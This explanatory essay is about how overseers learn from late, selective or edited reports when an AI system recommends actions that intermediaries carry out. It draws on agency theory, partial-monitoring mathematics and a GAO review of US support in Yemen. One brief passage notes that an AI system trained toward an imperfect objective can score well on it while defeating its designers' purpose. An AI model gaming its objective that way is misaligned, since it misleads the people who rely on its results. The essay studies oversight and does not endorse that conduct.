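# Overseeing AI-informed actions carried out through intermediaries the overseer cannot observe

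## What can an overseer not see when others carry out the action?

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to recommend decisions that a human official approves and somebody else carries out. The official is responsible for the decision but is seldom there when it takes effect, and learns how it went from what others notice and report. Economists have long studied the human side of this arrangement as the principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another who cannot fully observe them. A small invented example helps show how the problem changes when the process starts with an AI system.

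Suppose a city water department uses an AI system to pick out accounts for disconnection. The system matches unpaid bills to a map of street valves and recommends which valves to close. An official reads each recommendation and signs the order, then a contractor's crew closes the valve and marks the job "completed". In houses split into flats, the system sometimes matches a debt to the wrong valve. The name, the debt and the warning letters in the file are all correct, so the official signs, and the crew cuts off the water to a downstairs tenant who has paid every bill. She rings the number on the contractor's van, the crew comes back two days later, and the contractor logs a "reconnection". The official's monthly report gives only the number of orders, 412, and the share completed within 48 hours, 98 per cent.

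The official is the *overseer*, the person or body answerable for an action and able to change the rules that govern it. Economists call this the "principal". The contractor is an *intermediary*, any person, organisation or AI agent that carries out the action or passes it on for the overseer. If the contractor hires a subcontractor, that is a second intermediary, and the sequence of intermediaries between the overseer and the final action is the *delegation chain*. Longer chains are harder to watch because the official has a contract only with the contractor, so the subcontractor owes the official no reports. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that the party at the top then ends up monitoring how well the middle party monitors the bottom one.

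The tenant's phone call was *outcome feedback*, information about what an action did in the world rather than whether it followed procedure. The call reached the contractor but not the official, who instead got the 98 per cent figure. That figure is a *proxy measure*, a quantity the overseer can observe and uses in place of the outcome it cares about. Outcome feedback can also come late, cover only some of the cases, or change on the way up to the overseer.

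Public bodies rely on figures like that one. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in an essay on police departments in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Performance Measures for the Criminal Justice System*, argued that proxies almost always measure process, such as response times and arrest rates, and may have no relation to crime or public order. He also thought city-wide crime figures were inadequate, because they rise and fall for reasons the police do not control. He wanted departments to measure on a smaller scale, for instance by hiring a resident to walk a street at set times and count the drug dealers. A count like that does not pass through the police, whose work it measures.

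### Conduct, knowledge and result

The official in the example may not know what the crew did, what the crew knew, or what happened to the tenants. The official could learn one of these and still know little about the other two.

Even if the official hears about the tenant who lost her water, that result doesn't show whether the crew ignored the flat number on the valve or checked it carefully but the number was wrong. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called this hidden action and gave the example of a car collision, where everyone can see the damage but not how much care the driver took. The difficulty comes from chance, because if the act alone determined the outcome, the principal could infer the act from the outcome.

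If the crew wears a body camera, the official can watch them knock, wait, and close the valve named on the order. But the video does not show that a caretaker told the same crew a month ago that a plumber had swapped the valves. Arrow calls this hidden information. The principal may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one, because the agent has observed something the principal has not.

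Even with the video and the crew's notes, the official would not know how long the tenant went without water or whether anyone in the flat was ill, because all of that happened after the van left.

Classic agency theory helps least with this last gap. In Arrow's basic model, the principal sets a rule in advance that ties the agent's fee to the results the principal observes. Paying by results is the standard remedy for hidden conduct, but an overseer who cannot observe the results cannot use it.

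The organisation theorist Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, started from the premise that an organisation can measure only people's behaviour and its outputs. Managers of a tin-can plant understand the process perfectly, so they can watch the workers and machines and know the cans are good without inspecting them. The owner of a fashion boutique does not know what makes a good buyer but can count sales, markdowns and leftover dresses. The Apollo moon programme allowed both kinds of control, and hundreds of ground controllers followed every step because a single failure would have been too damaging. A corporate research laboratory allows neither, because nobody can specify the behaviour that leads to a discovery, and a discovery's value may not be clear for fifty years.

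Ouchi thought the laboratory's only remaining option was to choose people very carefully and rely on shared values and professional ritual, which he called clan control. He also warned that clan control works poorly with turnover and mixed workforces, and a city that puts its contracts out to tender every few years will have a lot of both.

In the tin-can plant, watching behaviour can stand in for seeing results only because somebody already knows which behaviour produces good cans. An official who insists that crews knock twice and photograph the valve assumes that these steps prevent wrong disconnections. If the valve map is wrong, the crews can follow every step and still cut off the wrong flat. Somebody has to look at results at least some of the time to find such errors.

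### Bad incentives and missing means

Sometimes an overseer doesn't know what happened because the intermediary gains from that ignorance. *Moral hazard* is the problem that arises when an intermediary's conduct is hidden and its interests differ from the overseer's. The term comes from insurance, where Arrow noted that a fire policy makes the owner less careful and can even make arson profitable. Moral hazard requires both hidden conduct and differing interests. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background to that year's economics prize, explains that full insurance would do no harm if everybody were equally careful with or without it, and that an insurer who could see every careless act could cover true accidents in full and refuse other claims. The water contractor meets both conditions. Nobody watches it work, and because it earns a fee per closed valve,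 it gains by skipping the ten-minute check of the flat number.

A central result of contract theory, which Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell reached separately in 1979, is that pay should depend on every outcome that carries information about conduct. The department could dock the contractor's pay for each wrong disconnection, and compare it with the contractor in the next district so that a bad map does not count against the crew. But the weaker the link between effort and measured result, the less pay should depend on the measure. Strong rewards for what is easy to count, such as speed, also draw effort away from everything else, which is why the Academy warns that teachers paid by test scores may neglect creativity and independent thinking. Oliver Hart and two co-authors showed in 1997 that when a contract cannot spell out quality, a private contractor's incentive to cut costs is typically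 too strong.

In practice, people often ignore the theory that pay should depend on results when effort cannot be observed. Medicine is close to a perfect case of the problem because patients cannot monitor their doctors' efforts, yet Arrow observed that doctors' fees do not depend on how the patient fares.

Moral hazard is also only part of the story, and I would resist the habit of treating every missing report as a concealed one.

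Even a scrupulous crew on a fixed salary may close the valve, drive to the next street, and know no more than the official does about whose tap ran dry. Wilson gives the example of a good inner-city high school that may send many graduates into jobs at Lockheed or the Bank of America. The school has every reason to publish how many, but it doesn't know, because no routine report captures the hiring and it may come a year or two after graduation.

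Both causes can occur in one relationship. *Civilians and “By, With, and Through”* (2018), a brief on partnered military operations from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy research institute, warns that partner forces may have political motives that lead them to misidentify combatants. It also lists a lack of military investigative capacity among the risks. The two causes call for different responses, because penalties may change the conduct of a partner that hides what it knows but do not supply investigators to a partner that has none. Penalties may also lead an honest partner to report less.

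### What an AI system adds

Fifty clerks matching debts to valves would make mostly different mistakes, but the AI system matches every account the same way, so a single fault affects every house of the same kind. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which summarises research on *algorithmic monoculture* (the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a type), when several institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears. Buying from different vendors may not help much. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites evidence that separate systems built on shared pre-trained components tend to exclude the same individuals.

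"Perfectly" is too strong for many current systems, whose output can vary even when the input does not. People share errors too. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mention hiring managers favoring attractive candidates. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and one of their points directly counters the worry here. With a single algorithm, outcomes trace back to a single ranking, which might make discrimination and other faults easier to find. Fifty wrong disconnections, all in subdivided houses, do form a pattern that fifty clerks' varied mistakes would not. But in their example the outcome is who got hired, which employers know. The water official would need a list of who lost water, which the contractor has filed under "reconnections".

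The reports that come back may also shape the system's next version. If the department retrains the system on completed jobs, the training data will include the tenant's disconnection as a success, and each recurrence will slightly reinforce the fault. This can happen without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that most present-day AI agents have no hidden agenda, yet a system trained towards an imperfect objective can still score well on it in ways that defeat its designers' purpose.

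A system that learns from its own past choices can also go wrong even when every report is accurate, because nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a thousand people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each taking whichever had the better record so far. If the better option did badly early on, people could stop trying it and never learn that it was better. The simulated people failed to identify the better option more often when they all shared one record than when they were split into groups that each kept their own. In the water department, the neglected option might be a payment plan that went badly with its first few customers. A single system could try such options deliberately, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept worse choices now to get better ones later.

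The company that built the system may be outside the delegation chain. It tested the product before selling it, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. The report, written for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It also lists poor sharing of information about incidents and the difficulty of keeping logs across scattered infrastructure as obstacles to monitoring. In the water example, the developer could repair the matching fault but doesn't know about it. The contractor has the evidence but no reason to think it concerns software. The official who could order a review has only the 98 per cent figure.

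### Approving an action and learning from many

A human official approved every disconnection, judging each one beforehand on the information in the file. An official can do this conscientiously for years without learning from the results, because learning requires comparing what the department expected with what happened, over enough cases for a fault to stand out, and then changing the rule. More careful reading would not have saved the tenant, because nothing in her neighbour's file was visibly wrong.

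Approval also has practical limits. Tomašev and colleagues describe human checkpoints as a potential bottleneck, because the effort of verifying long chains of machine reasoning and switching between contexts makes errors harder to spot. But approval can stop a harm before it happens, whereas learning from a wrong disconnection can only help later tenants. Preventing harm matters most when nobody can undo the action.

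A department could instead let the system issue routine orders unsigned and have someone phone thirty households a month, chosen at random from the addresses where a crew has closed a valve and from the flats next door. It would lose the chance to catch a bad order in advance, but within a few months it would probably know about the subdivided houses, provided that someone compared the answers with the system's recommendations and had the authority to change the matching rule.

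## When can an overseer learn from late, selective or edited reports?

A department that phones thirty households a month gets its results within weeks, chooses whom to ask and hears from the tenants themselves. Reports that come up a delegation chain are often late, and they are often *filtered feedback*, meaning outcome feedback that reaches the overseer with some results missing or altered. A report that is only late is still true, so the overseer can learn from it once it arrives. Waiting does not help when a record omits whole groups of cases or lists failures as successes.

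### Late results

The water department issues 412 disconnection orders a month. If the official first hears of a wrong disconnection three months after it happens, they will have signed another 1,236 orders under the same matching rule by then. If one order in a hundred is wrong, about a dozen of those will wrongly cut off a tenant's water.

Researchers who study repeated decisions measure such losses as *regret*, the learner's total loss beyond that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Some regret is unavoidable, so they judge a learner by how fast its regret grows. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, count a learner as succeeding if its regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, because its average loss per decision then approaches that of the best fixed choice. If regret doubles whenever the number of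 decisions doubles, the learner is getting no closer to that choice.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the effect of delay depends on whether the process producing the results changes over time. If each option's results follow a fixed probability distribution, delay adds to regret by at most the largest number of results outstanding at any moment, multiplied by how much worse the inferior options are. The department's loss on the dozen tenants is of this kind and occurs only once.

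If the pattern can shift while reports are in transit, delay multiplies their bound on regret instead of adding to it. Mathematicians call such a problem adversarial, meaning that they assume nothing about how outcomes arise, not that anyone is hostile. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of a learning procedure in rotation. After a copy makes a decision, it sits idle until its result comes back, and other copies make the decisions in between. Each copy therefore learns from only a fraction of the record. Suppose there are 10,000 decisions, every result arrives 99 decisions late, and the procedure's regret without delay grows as the square root of the number of decisions, so that it would be about 100. With the delay, the rotation needs 100 copies. Each makes 100 decisions and has a regret of about 10, so the total is about 1,000.

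A single learner that updates whenever a result arrives can do better than the rotating copies. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* by bounding how far the learner's choices can drift during the delay. With K options, T decisions and a delay of d decisions, the lowest regret any learner can guarantee is of order √((K + d)T), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the rotating copies guarantee only √((d + 1)KT). The difference is small with two options. With 100 options and the same delay of 99, the rotating copies' bound over 10,000 decisions is 10,000, which is worthless because a learner cannot lose more than one unit per decision. The better bound is about 1,400, compared with 1,000 when there is no delay. A constant delay therefore slows learning but does not prevent it, even in a shifting world.

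These bounds measure delay by the number of decisions made while waiting for a result, so an AI system that speeds up decisions can increase the delay even if reports take no longer to arrive. If clerks used to prepare 40 orders a month, a three-month wait left 120 results outstanding. If an AI system raises the rate to 412 orders a month, the same wait leaves 1,236.

The bounds also rest on assumptions that a real reporting system may break. Joulani and colleagues assume that every result is labelled with the decision it belongs to, but the contractor's "reconnection" entry omits the order that made the reconnection necessary. For the stable case, they also assume that the length of the delay is unrelated to the result. Complaints probably take longer to process than completed jobs. If so, the most recent months of the record will always look better than they were.

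People handle delay worse than these algorithms do. The best-known evidence comes from the Beer Distribution Game, which Sterman used as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Every week each of them ships beer down the chain and orders more from above, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Beer arrives about four weeks after it is ordered. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case on backorder costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first few weeks, then eight a week for the rest of the game.

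That single step sent orders swinging up and down the chain. The average team ran up costs of about $2,000, roughly ten times what a well-tuned simple ordering rule would have cost. Sterman found that players failed to allow for beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compares them to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes. Most players also blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused, which drew their attention away from what they could fix. The water official could easily make the same mistakes. If the department tightens the matching rule in March and complaints keep coming in April, all about orders signed in February, the official may tighten it again for no reason.

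In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player in the beer game the distribution of customer demand in advance, and the swings in orders persisted. But Fu and Gonzalez found that performance improved significantly with repeated practice, contrary to the earlier view that people lack the mental ability for such tasks. Their result fits the mathematics, because players get complete and accurate, though late, information about their own stock and costs, and they can play again.

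### Results that exist for only some decisions

A department that refuses a household a payment plan never learns whether that household would have paid, so its record has *selective labels*, meaning it holds the true result only for cases decided one way. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that this obstructs the testing of AI systems that inform human decisions, because the evaluators' data come from the decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

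Bail is the standard example. A judge learns whether a defendant comes back to court only if the judge releases her. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge, who can also see and hear them, jails the 40 who seem unreliable and releases 60, of whom 6 fail to return. A model trained on the files and the known results will learn a failure rate of 10 per cent and apply it to all 100. If 16 of the jailed 40 would have failed to return, the true rate is 22 per cent. The model would recommend releasing everybody, and the record would contain no evidence against that recommendation.

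Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, found a partial way round this. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers begin with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since the record contains all their results. They let the model choose which of these people to jail until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and then compare the failures. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges in this way on New York City bail cases. They estimated that a model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. ("Crime" is their shorthand for whatever bail is meant to prevent, which in New York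 is mainly missed court dates.)

This method needs judges who differ in leniency. If a single AI system replaces them and applies one threshold to every case, there are no decisions by a more lenient judge to show what happens to the people the system would refuse. Somebody then has to create that evidence deliberately, for example by approving a few refused cases at random. Appeals supply some of it, but only from people who choose to appeal.

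Retraining on a selective record corrects a system that is too generous, because the record includes the payment plans that fail, but not one that is too harsh, because refusals produce no results. Suppose four in five households of every type would keep up a payment plan, and the system drops any type in which fewer than seven of the first ten households do. About 12 per cent of the types will fail that test by chance, although they are as reliable as the rest. Each retraining uses the same ten results for those types, so the system refuses them again. Households of the types that passed go on repaying at 80 per cent, so the programme's overall figures look healthy.

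### Failures that arrive as successes

With selective labels, the official at least knows which results are missing. But if the contractor files a wrong disconnection under "reconnection", the record shows no gap, because the entry looks like any other finished job.

If each of n links in a delegation chain passes on a bad result with probability p, and nobody invents failures, then a share pⁿ of the failures reaches the overseer. For example, if a crew, a subcontractor and a contractor each pass on 70 per cent of the bad results they know about, the overseer learns of only 34.3 per cent of the failures (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even though each link reports most of what it knows. A true failure rate of 10 per cent then looks like 3.4 per cent.

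Collecting more reports cannot correct the figure, because the official sees only the product r = q × pⁿ, where q is the true failure rate. Any value of q between r and 100 per cent produces the same r if p is the nth root of r/q. The rows below all describe a chain with three links.

| True failure rate | Share of bad results each link passes on | Failure rate the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 100% | 3.4% |
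| 10% | 70% | 3.4% |
| 27% | 50% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 32.5% | 3.4% |

A million reports would give a more precise estimate of the right-hand column, but every row would still fit them. The official can conclude only that the true rate is at least 3.4 per cent, assuming nobody invented failures.

Changes in the reported failure rate over time are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the department starts docking the contractor's pay for each reported mistake, and every link becomes less likely to pass on a report, so that p drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The reported failure rate falls from 3.4 to 1.25 per cent. Just as many tenants lose their water, but the official will probably credit the penalty with an improvement.

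To estimate the true failure rate, the official needs a source outside the chain from which to learn p, or at least pⁿ, the share of failures that get through. If the phone survey finds 20 wrong disconnections and 7 of them appear as failures in the contractor's reports, then about 35 per cent of failures are getting through. Dividing the reported rate of 3.4 per cent by 0.35 gives a true rate of about 10 per cent. Because 20 cases is a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share getting through runs from 15 to 59 per cent, which puts the true failure rate between about 6 and 22 per cent. The official still learns far more about the true rate this way than from the reports alone.

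Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when a database marks some of the positive cases and leaves everything else blank. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* uses the term *propensity score* for the probability that a true positive is marked, and describes how it can vary from case to case. Whether a sick person sees a doctor, for example, depends on how bad the symptoms are and whether the person can afford it. Tenants surely differ in the same way. If the department wrongly cuts off 10 per cent of households in each of two districts, and 60 per cent of these errors are reported in the richer district but only 20 per cent in the poorer, the reports will show rates of 6 and 2 per cent. An official who relied on those figures would send help to the richer district because its tenants were more willing to complain, even though the error rate was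 the same in both.

### What the signals can distinguish

*Partial monitoring* is the mathematical study of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker sees a signal rather than the loss. It gives a general test for whether an overseer can learn from a given kind of report.

Each problem, or "game", consists of two tables with a row for every action and a column for every possible outcome. The *loss matrix* gives the loss from each action under each outcome, and the *signal matrix* gives what the learner sees. In every round, the learner picks a row and the outcome determines the column. The learner incurs the loss in the cell where they meet but sees only the matching cell of the signal matrix. The learner knows both tables from the start but isn't told the column.

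Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, classified almost all games with two outcomes by how fast the best possible learner's worst-case regret grows. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the classification for every game with finitely many actions and outcomes. There are four classes, called trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. Over T rounds, this regret is zero in trivial games and, ignoring logarithmic factors, grows as T^(1/2) in easy games, T^(2/3) in hard games and T in hopeless games.

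In a trivial game, one action is at least as good as all the others whatever happens, so there is nothing to learn. In any other game, the learner has to find out which of two rival actions has the lower loss, and the game's class depends on which actions can provide that evidence. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) describes the two relevant conditions informally. A game is *globally observable* if the learner can use the signals to estimate the difference in loss between any two actions, though the useful signals may come from a third action that is itself a poor choice. A game is *locally observable* if the learner can make each comparison using only actions that do at least as well as the two being compared, so gathering evidence adds little loss. A locally observable game is easy, one that is only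 globally observable is hard, and one that is neither is hopeless.

### Continuing or stopping a programme

Suppose a city council must decide 10,000 times, once for each batch of orders, whether to continue or stop its disconnection programme. Each batch is either sound or faulty. Continuing with a faulty batch causes one unit of loss. Stopping a sound batch also causes one unit of loss, because the city fails to collect money it is owed.

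| Loss | Sound batch | Faulty batch |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1 |
| Stop | 1 | 0 |

Everything now depends on the signals.

Suppose continuing reveals the result, because tenants can reach the council directly, but stopping reveals nothing. This is a version of the *apple tasting* problem, in which an orchard must either sell each apple untasted or taste it, which shows whether it is rotten but makes it unsellable. Tasting is the cautious choice and continuing is the risky one, but this doesn't change the mathematics. Antos and colleagues showed that the game is easy, meaning that regret grows as T^(1/2), which is of order 100 for 10,000 batches. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) notes that this holds whether outcomes follow a fixed distribution or an arbitrary sequence.

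The square root comes from a trade-off that Bartók and colleagues describe. If one action is worse than the other by a small amount δ per round, the learner needs about 1/δ² trials to notice. Each trial of the worse action loses δ, so the learner loses about 1/δ before noticing. A learner who never notices loses δT over T rounds. The smaller of these two losses is largest when δ is 1/√T, where both equal √T. With 10,000 batches, the worst case is a difference of 0.01 per batch, and the loss is about 100 units either way. The council gets this guarantee only if it keeps running an occasional batch after the programme has begun to look bad. Otherwise a few unlucky batches could lead it to stop the programme and so stop collecting evidence, as happened with the payment plans.

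Now suppose that neither continuing nor stopping reveals anything, and that the council can learn about a batch only by holding it back and sending an inspector. Each inspection adds one unit of loss, whatever the inspector finds. Antos and colleagues describe the same game as a spam filter that can ask the user for the correct label, a problem known as *label-efficient prediction*. The game is hard because inspecting is never the best thing to do with a batch, so every inspection adds to the council's regret. If the council inspects m of the T batches, it loses m units, and its estimate of how often batches are faulty is off by about 1/√m. If that error leads it to the wrong choice for the remaining batches, it loses up to about T/√m more. The two losses balance when m is T^(2/3). For 10,000 batches, that means about 464 inspections and a regret of the same order.

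How fast regret grows also depends on the price of inspection. Lattimore and Szepesvári analysed this game with an inspection cost of c units instead of one. Regret grows as T^(2/3) if c is above one half, but only as about T^(1/2) if c is one half or less. This is because continuing and stopping both lose half a unit on average when sound and faulty batches are equally common. An inspection that costs less than that is then the best choice even apart from the information it provides, so the council learns from an action it already had good reason to take. If a wrong decision on a batch costs the city £200, cutting the cost of an inspection from £120 to £90 slows the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to about T^(1/2).

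A learner can also fail a hard game by always choosing the action that might still turn out best. A council that does this will never send an inspector, because inspecting can never be the best action. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that optimism and Thompson sampling, two of the most popular learning methods, are not enough for every type of partial monitoring game. They recommend information-directed sampling, which weighs the square of an action's expected loss against its expected information gain. This rule will choose an action with a high expected loss if it provides enough information.

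Finally, suppose there is no inspector and every report records a success. The two columns of the signal matrix are now identical, and the game is hopeless. The council receives the same reports whether every batch is sound or every batch is faulty, so it continues with the same share x of the batches in both cases. Its regret is xT if the batches are faulty and (1 − x)T if they are sound, and one of these must be at least T/2. With 10,000 batches, the council stands to lose at least 5,000 units in one of the two cases, whatever rule it uses to interpret the reports.

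| What the council can see | Class of game | Order of regret | For 10,000 batches | Per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing reveals the result | Easy | T^(1/2) | 100 | 0.01 |
| Only a paid inspection reveals it | Hard | T^(2/3) | 464 | 0.046 |
| Every report records a success | Hopeless | T | 10,000 | 1 |

The figures leave out constants, so only their relative growth means much. With a million batches they would be 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000.

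Whether the official can learn from reports passed through the three-link chain depends on knowing what share of failures gets through. If the official knows that the share is 34.3 per cent, the reports are a noisy but usable signal. The official can multiply the reported rate by about three and learn, though more slowly than from direct reports. If the official does not know the share, the situation is as bad as receiving no bad reports at all. Suppose stopping the programme is worthwhile only if more than 5 per cent of disconnections are wrong. A reported rate of 3.4 per cent is consistent with a true rate of 3.4 per cent, at which the city should continue, and with a true rate of 10 per cent, at which it should stop. Because the reports are the same in both cases, the official will keep losing at a constant rate in at least one of them.

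### Where the theorem stops

Antos and colleagues assume that signals follow a fixed rule which the learner knows, and that outcomes do not change in response to what the learner does. But a contractor with something to lose does respond to the council's actions. If the council starts inspecting batches with many "reconnections", the contractor can file them as "meter maintenance", and the signal matrix the council relied on no longer describes the reports it receives. The guarantee therefore covers bad reporting only if it is consistent, and moral hazard gives intermediaries a reason to change how they report.

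This is the theorem's most serious limit for oversight, because an overseer cannot tell from the reports alone when the reporting rule has changed. If p can change in response to penalties or inspections, the council would have to keep re-estimating it from evidence the contractor does not handle.

Two other limits matter less here, but they are reasons not to read the table as a forecast. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, warn that the theorem describes only how regret grows over time, and that the constants differ from game to game and are poorly understood. An easy game with a huge constant can produce more regret than a hard one for years. The four classes also assume a finite list of outcomes, such as "sound or faulty", which rules out outcomes like the number of hours a family spent without water. Di Gennaro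 and colleagues cite a result that with infinitely many outcomes, regret can grow at essentially any power of T between one half and one.

The theorem describes the worst case. Bartók and colleagues designed an algorithm that can reach a regret of about √T even in some hard games, provided that the outcomes stay within favourable limits. For instance, an overseer needs few inspections to recognise a plainly terrible programme.

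Low regret is a modest standard because it compares the council only with the best single action on its list. If continuing and stopping are both bad policies, the council can have almost no regret and still do a lot of harm. The remedy may be an action that is not on the list, such as repairing the valve map.

### Why experience can mislead an overseer

An official facing a hopeless game may well feel sure of doing a good job. *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) attributes people's confidence in judgements of little value largely to selective labels. A grant committee sees how the winners do but hardly ever sees how the losers would have done. If 80 per cent of all applicants would have succeeded, about 80 per cent of the winners will succeed even if the committee picks them at random, and its members will remember a long run of good choices. The grant itself also helps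 the winners, which makes the committee look even better.

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting where a person learns something from the setting where they apply it. A learning environment is *kind* if the two settings match closely and *wicked* if they do not. For example, a forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow and checks the next day whether it rained works in a kind environment.

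Hogarth illustrates a wicked environment with the physician Lewis Thomas's account of an early twentieth-century New York doctor known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. The doctor felt patients' tongues, going from bed to bed without washing his hands. Many of the patients he picked out developed typhoid a week or two later because he had infected them. The results he saw were true and reached him within weeks, but another twenty years of practice could only have made him more certain of his diagnoses.

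The water official learns from completed jobs and applies the lesson to people's homes. Another ten years of completion figures would come from the same setting as the last ten, so they would raise the official's confidence without adding information about tenants. Hogarth and his co-authors suggest comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply the lesson to decide where to intervene. They report that people judge probabilities better when someone restructures the environment to be kind. For the official, that would mean getting some results from the homes, including those where the department decided to do nothing.

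## What does the United States learn about harm done by its partner forces?

In many of its wars the United States leaves most of the ground fighting to partner forces, an approach the military calls working "by, with, and through" partners. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, explained in 2018 that partners lead the operations and the United States supports them, under terms set by US law and agreements with the partner. In Syria the partner was the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led alliance that fought Islamic State on the ground while American aircraft and artillery struck from a distance. In Somalia the partner is the army's Danab brigade, which the United States trains and advises.

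How much the United States can learn depends largely on who fires the weapon. It holds the flight records and video when an American pilot drops a bomb at a partner's request, but may hold little more than the sales contract when a partner buys the bomb and drops it a year later on a target of its own choosing. InterAction (2019), an alliance of aid organisations, warned that the United States and its partner may also assess outside information differently or have no way to share it with each other.

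### How a report would reach Washington

If a partner's jet hits a farmhouse and kills a family, a neighbour has to tell someone who will write it down. The partner's investigators have to accept that their aircraft did it and tell an American, who has to regard the news as something to report. Officials in Washington then have to find out whether an American bomb or American intelligence played a part. The report can get lost at any of these steps, and most of them failed in the war examined in *Yemen* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

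In 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, with the United Arab Emirates as its other main member, began fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that had seized Yemen's capital. An American adviser helped the coalition set up its own investigating body, the Joint Incidents Assessment Team. According to a State Department cable of March 2021, the team had completed 219 investigations. It had described 48 of them at press briefings. Of those 48, it held the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight and for damage to civilian property in four. A UN group of experts complained that the team kept finding "technical error" but the coalition's procedures did not appear to change.

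The Americans closest to the coalition were in a poor position to learn more. The Pentagon office in Saudi Arabia that manages most arms sales there told GAO that it does not track how the Saudis use the equipment. Pentagon officials added that US advisers could not observe the vast majority of Saudi operations, because policy, law and Congress limited American involvement.

Even an adviser who heard about the farmhouse might not have had to report it. Pentagon policy required staff abroad to report any sign that a partner was using American equipment against anything other than legitimate military targets. But the agency that runs the sales programme expected a report only when staff had credible information that the partner had broken the law of war, and a mistaken strike can kill a family without breaking that law. The offices in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates submitted no reports of either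 kind.

A monitoring group can bypass the partner and take the case directly to Washington. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 describes the procedure that follows. ("Department of War" has been the Defense Department's second name since September 2025.) The reviewing unit first tries to match the group's report with an American operation. If it cannot find one, it may recommend going no further. That would be correct for the farmhouse, because no American operation hit it, but the case would then end without anyone having recorded a death.

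### $54.6 billion of support

In fiscal years 2015 to 2021 the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. About $54.2 billion of this was weapons, equipment and training sold under sales agreements rather than given as aid. GAO concluded that neither the Pentagon nor the State Department had fully determined how far the support had contributed to civilian harm in Yemen, or reduced it. Neither could give an example of a report or investigation into what the two countries had hit with equipment bought under these agreements. UN investigators had meanwhile published detailed accounts of dozens of coalition strikes on civilians, including hospital patients, wedding guests and children on buses.

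The United States could follow its transactions closely when money or technology was at stake. After a congressional inquiry in 2018, the Pentagon reviewed more than three years of flight and fuel records for mid-air refuelling and asked the two countries for $261 million for flying hours and $38 million for fuel. American officials also investigated whether the Emirates had passed armoured vehicles to other groups in Yemen without permission. The monitoring programme for arms sales is meant to catch such transfers, but Pentagon officials told GAO that no mechanism tracks how a partner uses weapons it is allowed to have.

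The State Department objected that GAO's draft contained significant factual and analytical errors. It pointed to existing rules under which it weighs allegations of civilian harm before approving new sales, and said that it routinely investigated reports of harm and of unauthorised use. GAO reviewed the additional documents and replied that they did not fundamentally change its findings, because the investigations it could verify concerned unauthorised transfers, not misuse. The two positions are fairly close. State officials did follow the news, read intelligence and raise strikes with the coalition, and they paused two munitions sales over concern about civilians. But they could not produce records connecting particular strikes to particular American weapons, which an overseer needs to compare one sale, or one kind of bomb, with another.

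The Pentagon had a similar gap in what it knew about its own advice. US Air Forces Central Command reviewed its work with the Saudis from October 2017 to February 2019 and reported clear and substantial progress. One sign it cited was that the coalition's investigators gave a more rigorous press conference the day after an American seminar. But a former State Department adviser told GAO that the training concentrated on deliberate targeting, where planners choose targets well in advance, while most civilian casualties came from dynamic targeting, where they choose them at short notice. The Americans had no access to the Saudi cell that ran dynamic targeting, so they were judging the Saudis mainly on deliberate targeting, which did less of the harm.

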